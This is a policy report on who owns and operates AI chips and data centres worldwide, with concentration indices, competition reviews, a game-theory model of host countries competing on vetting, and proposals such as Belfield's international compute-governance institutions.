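Inspectors can find out which chips are in a building and perhaps who rents them, but they cannot learn from one site whether the same few companies are behind many others. That requires national or global figures, and the best-known ones are easy to misapply. Five American companies own about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but a Malaysian minister cannot conclude from this that they run 70 per cent of the data centres in Malaysia. Nor can a Kenyan regulator learn anything from it about the campus at Olkaria, which at full size would have needed almost a third of Kenya's installed generating capacity.

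Three things need to be measured separately: who owns the world's chips, who operates the data centres inside a country, and how much of that country's power, land or data one investor controls.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so researchers estimate ownership from sales. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI uses chip companies' revenue and estimated prices to work out how many chips the companies have sold. It then allocates the chips to buyers, using the chip companies' statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

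Epoch compares chips by converting them into "H100 equivalents" based on how many operations on 8-bit numbers they can perform per second. One of Google's recent processors counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which matter more than speed for some tasks.

By this measure, the industry had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents (million) | Share |
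|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips | 0.85 | 4.3% |
| xAI, the developer that is now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 2.8% |
| All Chinese companies together | 1.0 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 | 16% |

Even the largest owners' shares are uncertain by several percentage points. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' combined share at 71 per cent on its website, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, but at about two-thirds in its newsletter, up from roughly 60 per cent. The rise is similar in both, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

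The Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5 and 13 per cent. The figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as Alibaba reportedly did in Johor.

The main gap for a host state is that the ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* don't show where the chips are, because location was outside the project's scope. The paper also counts rented computing power as the cloud company's and simplifies joint ownership, so an outside investor's stake in a data centre may not appear.

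A separate Epoch list covers large AI data centres by location. In July 2026 it contained more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that this capacity was roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. By 18 November the list had grown to 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Some of the added sites may be ones that researchers had previously missed. A country with no site on the list may still have many smaller data centres.

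*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, used public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the performance in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. But the list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance, and it omits machines that their owners keep secret.

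All these figures go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch's Josh You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An owner that bought heavily in 2026 could have moved up several places in the ranking since the shares in the table were calculated.

### Working out the index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) reduces a table of shares to one number by squaring each owner's percentage and adding the results. Squaring gives large owners more weight. American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that. For the seven companies in the table, the sum is:

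25.0² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5.0² + 4.3² + 2.8²

= 625 + 306 + 156 + 132 + 25 + 18 + 8 = 1,270

The remaining 21.5 per cent belongs to owners whose individual shares are unpublished. If there are thousands of them, they add almost nothing to the total. Epoch's researchers think CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so each of the others should have less than 4.3 per cent. Five owners of about that size would add 5 × 18 = 90, so the total ranges from about 1,270 to 1,360. If the five hyperscalers own two-thirds instead of 71.5 per cent, the lower end falls to about 1,110. In all these cases, ownership of the world's AI chips counts as moderately concentrated.

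Grouping owners by home country gives a very different result, because all seven companies are American and together own 78.5 per cent.

78.5² ≈ 6,160

A host government that worries about American law applying to its data centres has reason to treat the seven companies as a group. A competition authority normally would not, because the companies compete with one another.

Counting by user changes the result in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total in operation was about 16 million H100 equivalents, which is less than the total sold because chips take time to install.

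| Developer, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents used (million) | 90% range (million) | Share of 16 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8% | 15 |

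The listed users' squared shares add up to an index of 326, about a quarter of the figure for owners. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were running, and the index rises to about 580. Unlisted users had more than 60 per cent of the total, but even if all of that belonged to companies as large as OpenAI, the index would stay just under 1,000.

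Use of computing power is less concentrated than ownership because the owners rent it to many customers and also run other software on it, such as the systems that choose advertisements. Google owns about three times as much computing power as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little but are among the three largest users.

The choice of market can reverse this conclusion. Among the five developers alone, OpenAI has 28 per cent of the combined computing power and SpaceXAI has 10 per cent, and the index is about 2,200. This figure is more relevant for judging which companies can train the most powerful models, though it overstates concentration because it leaves out Chinese and smaller developers.

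Whether a reviewer should count computing power by owner or by user depends on the risk. A government that fears losing its computing service needs to know the owner, who can end the rental. A government that wants to know who is training which models needs to know the user. A single contract can change the user without changing the owner. For example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. That gave a competitor computing power equal to half of what xAI had been using.

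The index for users may rise soon. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80 per cent within five years. If they divided that evenly, the index would be at least 40² + 40² = 3,200. Growth on this scale would require enormous further spending, according to the same analysis, so it may well slow before then.

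### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Which company runs a data centre matters legally as well as commercially, because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad, not only over anything on its territory. American and Chinese laws require companies to hand over certain data on government request, wherever they store it. So even if a government pays for a data centre at home, a foreign state may have a legal claim on its operator.

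In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123. For each country, they asked the search tool Perplexity the same question, then used Google and industry databases if it returned nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project, such as its funders, its operator and any delays. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

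A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only hardware or money.

Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment in dollars to represent computing capacity. This is reasonable in principle, because a $10 billion campus normally holds far more machines than a $50 million one. But a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. An AI data centre full of expensive chips also costs more than an ordinary one of the same size.

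| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company, except in China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they tend to be much larger. The figures are an initial estimate, and the largest source of doubt is the 36 per cent of investment with no identified operator, often in projects that were still at the planning stage. The American share of investment would be 84 per cent if American companies ran all of those projects and 48 per cent if they ran none. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 per cent.

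The headline figure of 53 per cent for foreign-operated investment also needs correcting. It adds all Chinese-run investment to the American share, but most Chinese-run investment is inside China, where the operators are domestic. Chinese-run investment outside China is only 1 per cent of the total, so the foreign share is closer to 49 per cent.

By one estimate, the United States could claim legal authority over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity, either because that capacity is on US territory or because US operators run it.

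0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 54 per cent figure for capacity on American soil comes from a count of hyperscale data centres by the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Such centres made up only 48 per cent of all data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. The calculation combines a share of one kind of data centre with a share of investment in all kinds, so 76 per cent is a rough guess. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host state objects.

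The dataset's age is a more serious problem. The dataset records $360 billion of investment in total, while companies announced $322 billion of cross-border data-centre projects in 2025 alone. Stargate UAE and Google's campus in Visakhapatnam both came after data collection ended.

Aykut and colleagues give more recent figures from fDi Markets on where the money for announced projects comes from. The figures cover 2016 to September 2025 and have no row for South Asia.

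| Destination | Announced foreign investment ($ billion) | From North America |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 336 | 59% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 244 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 71% |
| Africa | 33 | 39% |
| Middle East | 29 | 69% |

African companies supplied about a quarter of the investment in Africa, so the continent depends less on North American money than the other regions do. But a few deals can change small totals. Aykut and colleagues also report $41 billion of Chinese projects announced in Brazil in 2025, far more than the $6 billion in the table for all East Asian investment in Latin America. Most of these projects were probably announced after September. Adding them would cut the North American share in Latin America from 71 to about 39 per cent.

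In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins used the large cloud companies' own listings to see which countries had AI chips for rent. They separated countries with chips good enough for training advanced models from those with older chips, better suited to running finished ones. Most countries had neither. This method works well for finding out whether a service exists, but it doesn't show how many chips there are and misses private data centres.

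Leasing makes it harder to say who runs a data centre, because the building and the machines inside can have operators of different nationalities. Hyperscalers leased 52 gigawatts worldwide in 2026 and owned 39, according to DatacenterHawk figures reported in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Synergy, by contrast, found that 60 per cent of hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 was in data centres the hyperscalers had built themselves. DatacenterHawk's colocation total includes space that customers have reserved before it is built, which may explain part of the difference.

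### One investor's share of a country

None of these datasets measures how much of one country's power, land or data a single investor holds. A host government can calculate this from its own files, but it must first count companies that serve the same user as one. Suppose a country has 2,000 MW of dependable electricity supply and three project companies have each reserved 200 MW. Counted separately, each has 10 per cent, and together they add 3 × 10² = 300 to an index of reserved power that sums the squares of percentage shares. If all three serve the same AI developer, its share is 30 per cent and it adds 30² = 900.

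The calculation's accuracy depends on information about customers. Malaysia's planned disclosures would show each operator's share of data-centre electricity, but not each developer's share unless operators also had to name their largest tenants.

A reviewer should measure a company's land holdings as a share of suitable sites, including those it has reserved but not built on, rather than as a share of the country's land. Google's 601 acres are a negligible part of India but a large part of the farmland in a village such as Tarluvada. Competitors need land close to a strong substation and a fibre-optic cable, and there may be very little of it.

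Percentage shares are even less useful for measuring control over data, because several companies can hold the same records. Control depends on whether one company has exclusive rights and whether a rival could find a substitute. A developer with an exclusive licence for a broadcaster's archive may hold a tiny fraction of a country's data and still control most of the recorded speech in one of that country's languages.

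### What competition authorities have examined

Competition authorities have studied cloud companies and their partnerships with AI developers, but mainly to assess the effects on domestic markets. Amazon had 29 per cent of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of at least 1,410. National markets can be more concentrated. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, so the index there was at least 1,800.

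The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for their conduct. The CMA had separately examined several AI partnerships and blocked none. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic also fell outside its merger powers. Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI company Inflection counted as a merger, but the CMA cleared it.

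The European Commission similarly found in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms. It aimed to finish them within about a year.

In the United States, staff of the Federal Trade Commission published a study in January 2025 of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that this could make it harder for developers to change provider and could limit other companies' access to computing power. The study did not order any changes. Its main finding matters to host states because a developer that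 has committed its spending to one cloud company has less say over which countries its computing power comes from.

None of these inquiries was about one company accumulating sites or electricity in a third country. Competition law normally protects consumers and rivals in the authority's own market, so the CMA has no reason to ask whether an American company has taken most of the available power in Kenya unless this affects British customers. No international body has authority to decide such cases.

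The job therefore falls to the host state's authorities. In Kenya, the Competition Authority reviews mergers, and the competition commission of COMESA, a bloc of 21 African countries, reviews larger ones that cross borders. Merger control, like investment screening, does little about a company that builds its own campuses. An authority could act later if a dominant company abused its position, for example by holding grid connections to keep a competitor out, but it would have to prove the abuse. Electricity regulators, such as Kenya's EPRA or Malaysia's Energy Commission, can act earlier because a campus needs a supply contract. They could limit the share of dependable supply that any one end user may reserve, counting all its project companies together. No office adds up one investor's power, land and data unless the government tells it to.

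### Does concentration matter?

Critics of concentration worry first about access and price. InfoCom reports that only 1.8 per cent of colocation capacity worldwide was vacant in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.5 per cent a year earlier. Rents in Asia and the Pacific have risen noticeably, and specialist AI cloud companies have been paying more to get capacity sooner. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of tight supply in early 2026 and of a rise of about 30 per cent in the price of renting AI chips. A university in Kuala Lumpur has to compete for the same chips. Some of this would happen even with many buyers, because demand is growing faster than anyone can build. But a few very large buyers can reserve capacity years ahead, which smaller ones can't afford to do.

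The political worry is that a government may depend on companies it cannot regulate. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Even without any threat, a government with one foreign operator would find it hard to fine that company or refuse its next request for land, because the government may have nowhere else to run its services.

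Others see an advantage in concentration because a few companies are easier to supervise than thousands. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies could keep records of large AI projects, check developers' claims and enforce rules on governments' behalf. The ownership figures support this idea better than the site figures do. Rules binding five American companies would reach about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while inspecting every site on Epoch's July list would have reached about 27 per cent.

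However, the American government is best able to supervise these companies, and it has its own reasons to want them to stay large. Richardson and colleagues suggest that American policymakers look for ways to keep American operators in strategically important countries, since export controls may lose force if other countries develop substitutes. A host state benefits from American oversight only if it receives the resulting information. Supervision also doesn't require an industry of five companies. Financial regulators supervise thousands of banks, at greater cost, and few people argue that banks should merge to make supervision easier.

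Many host governments accept dependence in return for investment, and they have few alternatives. American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied projects that made up 93 per cent of the AI investment Richardson and colleagues recorded. Every AI project with published details of its graphics chips used American designs. A country that insists on a domestic operator therefore avoids American influence through the operating company but remains subject to export controls on the chips.

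The researchers also found reports of delays, cancellations or similar trouble in 12 per cent of projects overall. The share was 30 per cent in Malaysia, 21 per cent in Nigeria and 16 per cent in Kenya. These figures don't show whether domestic operators do worse than foreign ones, and they may understate the risk in countries where it is so high that nobody announces projects. Still, a government choosing between a foreign operator with customers and a local one without them may reasonably prefer the foreign one.

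The economic gains from AI depend less on hosting data centres than promoters suggest. Aykut and colleagues cite an estimate that AI spending added about $247 billion, or 1.6 per cent, to the combined output of eleven Asia-Pacific economies in 2024. Most of that came from companies using AI to become more productive, which they can often do through a data centre in another country. The benefits to weigh against dependence on one investor are those that need a local site, mainly jobs, tax revenue and faster service.

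The terms of a deal also affect how much a government stands to lose by depending on an investor. If the investor leaves, the government loses less when the building can house another company's machines, the grid connection returns to the utility, and ministries hold usable copies of their own data. It stands to lose more if it has also guaranteed the investor's income, as Microsoft and G42 reportedly asked Kenya to do.

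## Competition between host countries and proposals for joint vetting

When a government insists on safeguards or, like Kenya, refuses to guarantee an investor's income, it risks losing the project to another country. A developer comparing sites in three countries can tell each government what the other two have offered, and the governments cannot check these claims unless they talk to one another.

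### A game between two host countries

A simple game with invented numbers shows how competition between host countries weakens vetting. Countries A and B both want a data centre that would bring its host 10 points of benefit in tax, jobs and services. Each country chooses strict or light vetting before the developer decides where to build. Under light vetting, the host can expect 4 points of harm, such as unpaid grid costs and land disputes, which strict vetting would prevent. The developer chooses the country with lighter vetting, or chooses at random if both choose the same level.

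| | B vets strictly | B vets lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A vets strictly** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A vets lightly** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If countries A and B both vet strictly, each has an even chance of 10 points, worth 5 on average. If both vet lightly, each has an even chance of 6 points, worth 3 on average. Each country scores higher by vetting lightly, whatever the other does. Both therefore vet lightly and average 3, although they would have averaged 5 if both had vetted strictly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

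The outcome depends on how large the harm (h) is compared with the benefit (b).

Undercutting a strict rival pays if b − h > b ÷ 2, so h < b ÷ 2

Matching a light rival pays if (b − h) ÷ 2 > 0, so h < b

With a benefit of 10 and a harm below 5, light vetting is better for each country whatever its neighbour does. If the harm is above 10, the project does a country more harm than good, and strict vetting is always better. Between 5 and 10, neither country gains by undercutting a strict neighbour, but neither wants to be the only strict one, so the two governments may need only to promise each other to be strict and to share information. Below 5, each gains by breaking the promise, so an agreement needs penalties.

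The harm is greater where power is scarce, because electricity a data centre uses is not available to anyone else. Data centres in Ireland used 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 per cent of national demand, and directly employed about 3,300 people, according to *How we all pay for Big Tech* (Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie, 2026). They used roughly 2,800 megawatt-hours per job, compared with 32 in the German car industry. The researchers are critics of the industry, and their count of direct jobs leaves out jobs in construction and in the businesses that use the data centres.

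Strict vetting can also be a country's better choice if the developer has few alternatives. Suppose that, even if A vets strictly and B vets lightly, the developer chooses A with probability q because A has an undersea cable or many customers. Strict vetting is then worth 10q to A and light vetting is worth 3, so strict vetting is better for A if q exceeds 30 per cent.

Once a site is built, the host has an advantage because a developer that leaves loses its building and power equipment, but this advantage is weaker for data centres than for mines or dams. In *Let's welcome data centres*, V. Anantha Nageswaran and Poojari cite an estimate that computing hardware, which lasts around six years, makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. The developer can therefore reconsider the site each time it replaces the chips, while the host's new power lines last for decades. Nageswaran and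 Poojari want tenants to commit to minimum purchases, or provide guarantees, for as long as the grid and water works built for them will last. Nageswaran is India's chief economic adviser but was writing in a personal capacity.

### What countries have offered

Brazil changed its tax law to compete for data centres. According to Veja's *Lula sanciona incentivo que pode levar a corrida bilionária por data centers*, the finance ministry estimated that processing data in Brazil could cost 30 per cent more than abroad. On 15 September 2026 President Lula signed the Redata law, which suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment for up to five years. The government expects to give up R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and about R$1 billion in each of the next two years.

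Folha de Pernambuco's *Lula sanciona projeto que cria incentivos para instalação de data centers* reports that, in return for the incentives, companies must reserve at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the domestic market or public bodies, or else spend more on research in Brazil. They must also put 2 per cent of the investment that receives the incentives into research and innovation. The law provides for sanctions against companies that do not comply, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026).

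Brazil weakened the law's clean-energy requirement before passing it. The original conditions required 100 per cent clean or renewable energy, according to the law firm Machado Meyer's *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*. Another firm, BMA (2026), explains that the final text allows "renewable or low-emission" sources, which could include natural gas. Foreign competition may not be the reason for the change, since Brazil's energy minister publicly defended including gas. Correio Braziliense's *Regime especial de tributação reduz impostos para data centers* (2026) reports that officials were still discussing what "low-emission" covers on the day of the signing.

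Indian states compete with one another as well as with other countries. Nageswaran and Poojari list exemptions from electricity duty for up to two decades, subsidised tariffs and waived transmission charges. Gujarat's policy for 2026–29 covers only projects with at least 150 MW of computing load and caps total aid at 75 per cent of a project's eligible capital investment, paid over up to 20 years (Indian Infrastructure's *Gujarat government launches Data Centre Policy 2026-29*).

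The central government's tax holiday, which runs until 2047, has tighter conditions. Under the proposal in the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a foreign cloud company must use a data centre approved by the IT ministry and run by an Indian-owned or Indian-registered operator. It must also sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable. Nageswaran and Poojari consider this concession less costly than the states' offers, because India gives up tax on income that companies would mostly have booked elsewhere, while the states provide power, water and land below cost.

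Rich countries compete too. In the United States, 36 states offer tax incentives for data centres, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). But Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* that a sales tax exemption open to all businesses buying equipment is not a subsidy. Redata is a subsidy by that test, because a car factory cannot use it, although it offsets unusually high import taxes.

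### Do safeguards deter developers?

There is little direct evidence, and much of it comes from people in the industry. In *While Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks* (Osmonbekov, 2026), data-centre adviser James Mercer says developers are going "toward wherever power shows up first". Osmonbekov also reports that local demand has driven much of Latin America's data-centre growth, so Brazil may be giving tax relief to some projects that would have come anyway. According to Infinity Compliance's *Execution tops sops as states race to attract data centres*, Indian operators also rank power and approvals above incentives, which suggests that slow vetting may deter them more than demanding vetting with a firm deadline.

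A complete halt to approvals does move projects elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and many developers built across the border in Johor instead. Environmental enforcement may have less effect. Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026) reports that Finland halted work at two Google sites because the project company had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without a mandatory environmental assessment. The article, which is not a strong source, quotes Google as admitting that it fell short of its own standards and does not mention Google withdrawing.

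The developer's home government may matter more than either country in the game. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* notes that he did not say whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies only lease. A large enough tax would outweigh any concession a host could offer, and a host that had already given up its safeguards would have gained nothing in return.

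### Does a foreign site escape AI safety law?

AI safety laws require developers to test powerful models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Whether a developer can avoid these laws by training abroad depends on what makes the laws apply to it.

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

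California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers regardless of where their chips are. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and give California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws could still change, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

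Rules that apply because of a data centre's location rarely concern the AI models trained or run there. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* counts more than 100 countries that require companies to keep or process certain data within their territory. Data centres in the EU that can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy and water use.

| Who trains the model in Malaysia, and for what | EU AI Act | California's law |
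|---|---|---|
| Large American developer, for sale in Europe | Applies | Applies |
| Large American developer, for internal use only | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Kita Models, the hypothetical Japanese developer, for internal use and with no business in California | Probably does not apply | Hard to enforce |

A large American developer therefore avoids few safety laws by training in Malaysia. But training there puts the computers beyond the reach of Californian inspectors, who would have to rely on the company's reports or on help from Malaysia. Kita, however, could avoid both laws.

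A host could write its own rule for training runs and would not need to look only at the largest campuses. If an H100 averages 40 per cent of its top speed of 989 trillion calculations a second, a training run that reaches California's threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

About 29,000 chips could do this in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 40 MW, less than half the power planned for the first phase of Microsoft and G42's project in Kenya.

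### Proposals for shared standards and contracts

Neighbouring governments could cooperate on screening, as EU members do when they exchange information about investors and comment on one another's cases. Governments without screening laws could begin by telling each other which developers have approached them and what concessions those developers requested, so that a developer could not invent a rival offer.

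India has tried something similar among its own states. In October 2026 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a common framework for evaluating data centres. According to the Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*, states would compare the total land, power and tax support a project receives with the revenue, jobs and local purchases it brings. They would approve additional power only after grid upgrades were finished, and pay incentives as the project reached set milestones. Raj (2026), in *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres*, adds that states should draw up a water balance for the next 20 to 30 years.

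The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* reports that the framework is meant to support decisions, not to add regulation. In the game, such advice could keep states strict if they stood to lose by undercutting each other, but it would not stop a state that expected to gain from doing so. Nageswaran and Poojari support the framework but say it does little about tenants that leave early and does not ask data centres to pay the full cost of power and water.

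Governments could put such terms into a shared model contract. In 2011 the International Bar Association published a model agreement for mining projects, which gave governments a text to start from. A model contract helps a small ministry facing a developer's lawyers, and it lets outsiders see where the final deal departs from it. But a developer with other options can refuse the clauses. Governments that adopted the text would therefore have to agree on which clauses none of them would drop, and each would again be tempted to cheat.

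### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips to bring developers and governments under common rules. He models this partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept its safeguards.

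| Institution | What it would do | What it would mean for a host state |
|---|---|---|
| National rules based on computing power | Require risk assessments before large training runs, and reports and audits of large data centres | The host needs a regulator able to run them |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI | Outside experts could inspect large sites |
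| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop exports of the best chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards | No certified regulator, no large supply of chips |
| Allied public–private partnership led by the United States | Carry out the largest training runs jointly at secured sites | Fewer such projects for hosts outside the alliance |

Belfield expects modest early steps, such as a register of advanced chips that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Governments could also share aggregate figures on large data centres and on the large computing jobs that foreign customers run in them. For inspections, he suggests that auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared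 training run. The challenges do not reveal to the auditor what a chip is computing.

Some of the starting points have since disappeared. When Belfield was writing, a 2023 executive order required American companies to tell their government about large data centres and foreign computing jobs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting rules can also fail while they are in force. A&O Shearman describes compliance with the EU's energy reporting rule as low. Inspections would take even longer to set up. The IAEA agreed its model text for them in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

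The proposals also address only some of a host government's concerns. They target the few companies that train the largest models, on the assumption that progress will keep depending on more computing power. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train across many scattered sites. None of the four institutions would check how a company got its land or what it pays for electricity.

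Current diplomatic efforts do not fill the gap. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. As announced, neither obliges the two governments to disclose or limit what their companies run in third countries. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on pace and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator at Anthropic could ask about a training run in any country, but the host government would gain no right to the answer.

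### Is joint vetting protectionism?

Countries that already have most of the chips and data centres would benefit if their rules made it harder to build elsewhere. The Malaysian economist Jomo Kwame Sundaram and his co-author Bai make part of this case in *Data Centre Investments Bad Deals*, which describes American pressure on Malaysia and Thailand over Chinese firms' access to chips as an attempt to protect US technology. Trump gave critics further reason for suspicion on 20 November, when he said that the United States was "not allowing data centres to go into other countries", because China would take them all.

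Belfield acknowledges that his chip agreement could draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. This is a reasonable answer for a country that now needs a licence for every large order, but not for Kenya. The November 2026 rule requires no licence based on destination for Kenya, so the agreement would add a condition that Kenya might not have the staff to meet.

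A better answer is to let host states write the rules. Sundaram and Bai complain that hosts compete to offer cheap energy, land and water, but they are not against demanding terms. South-East Asian or African governments could cooperate to limit those offers without involving Washington. Belfield's agency would also have a duty to share benefits, including help with skills and computing infrastructure. He cites a French proposal for a "1% AI" scheme to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Without such funding, poorer states would bear the cost of the checks and gain little in return.

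The rules would also have to apply to rich countries' own data centres. The November 2026 rule does not, because it exempts American companies from the licence by destination. A register that covered Virginia as well as Johor would be much harder to call protectionist, but American companies might resist it. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.
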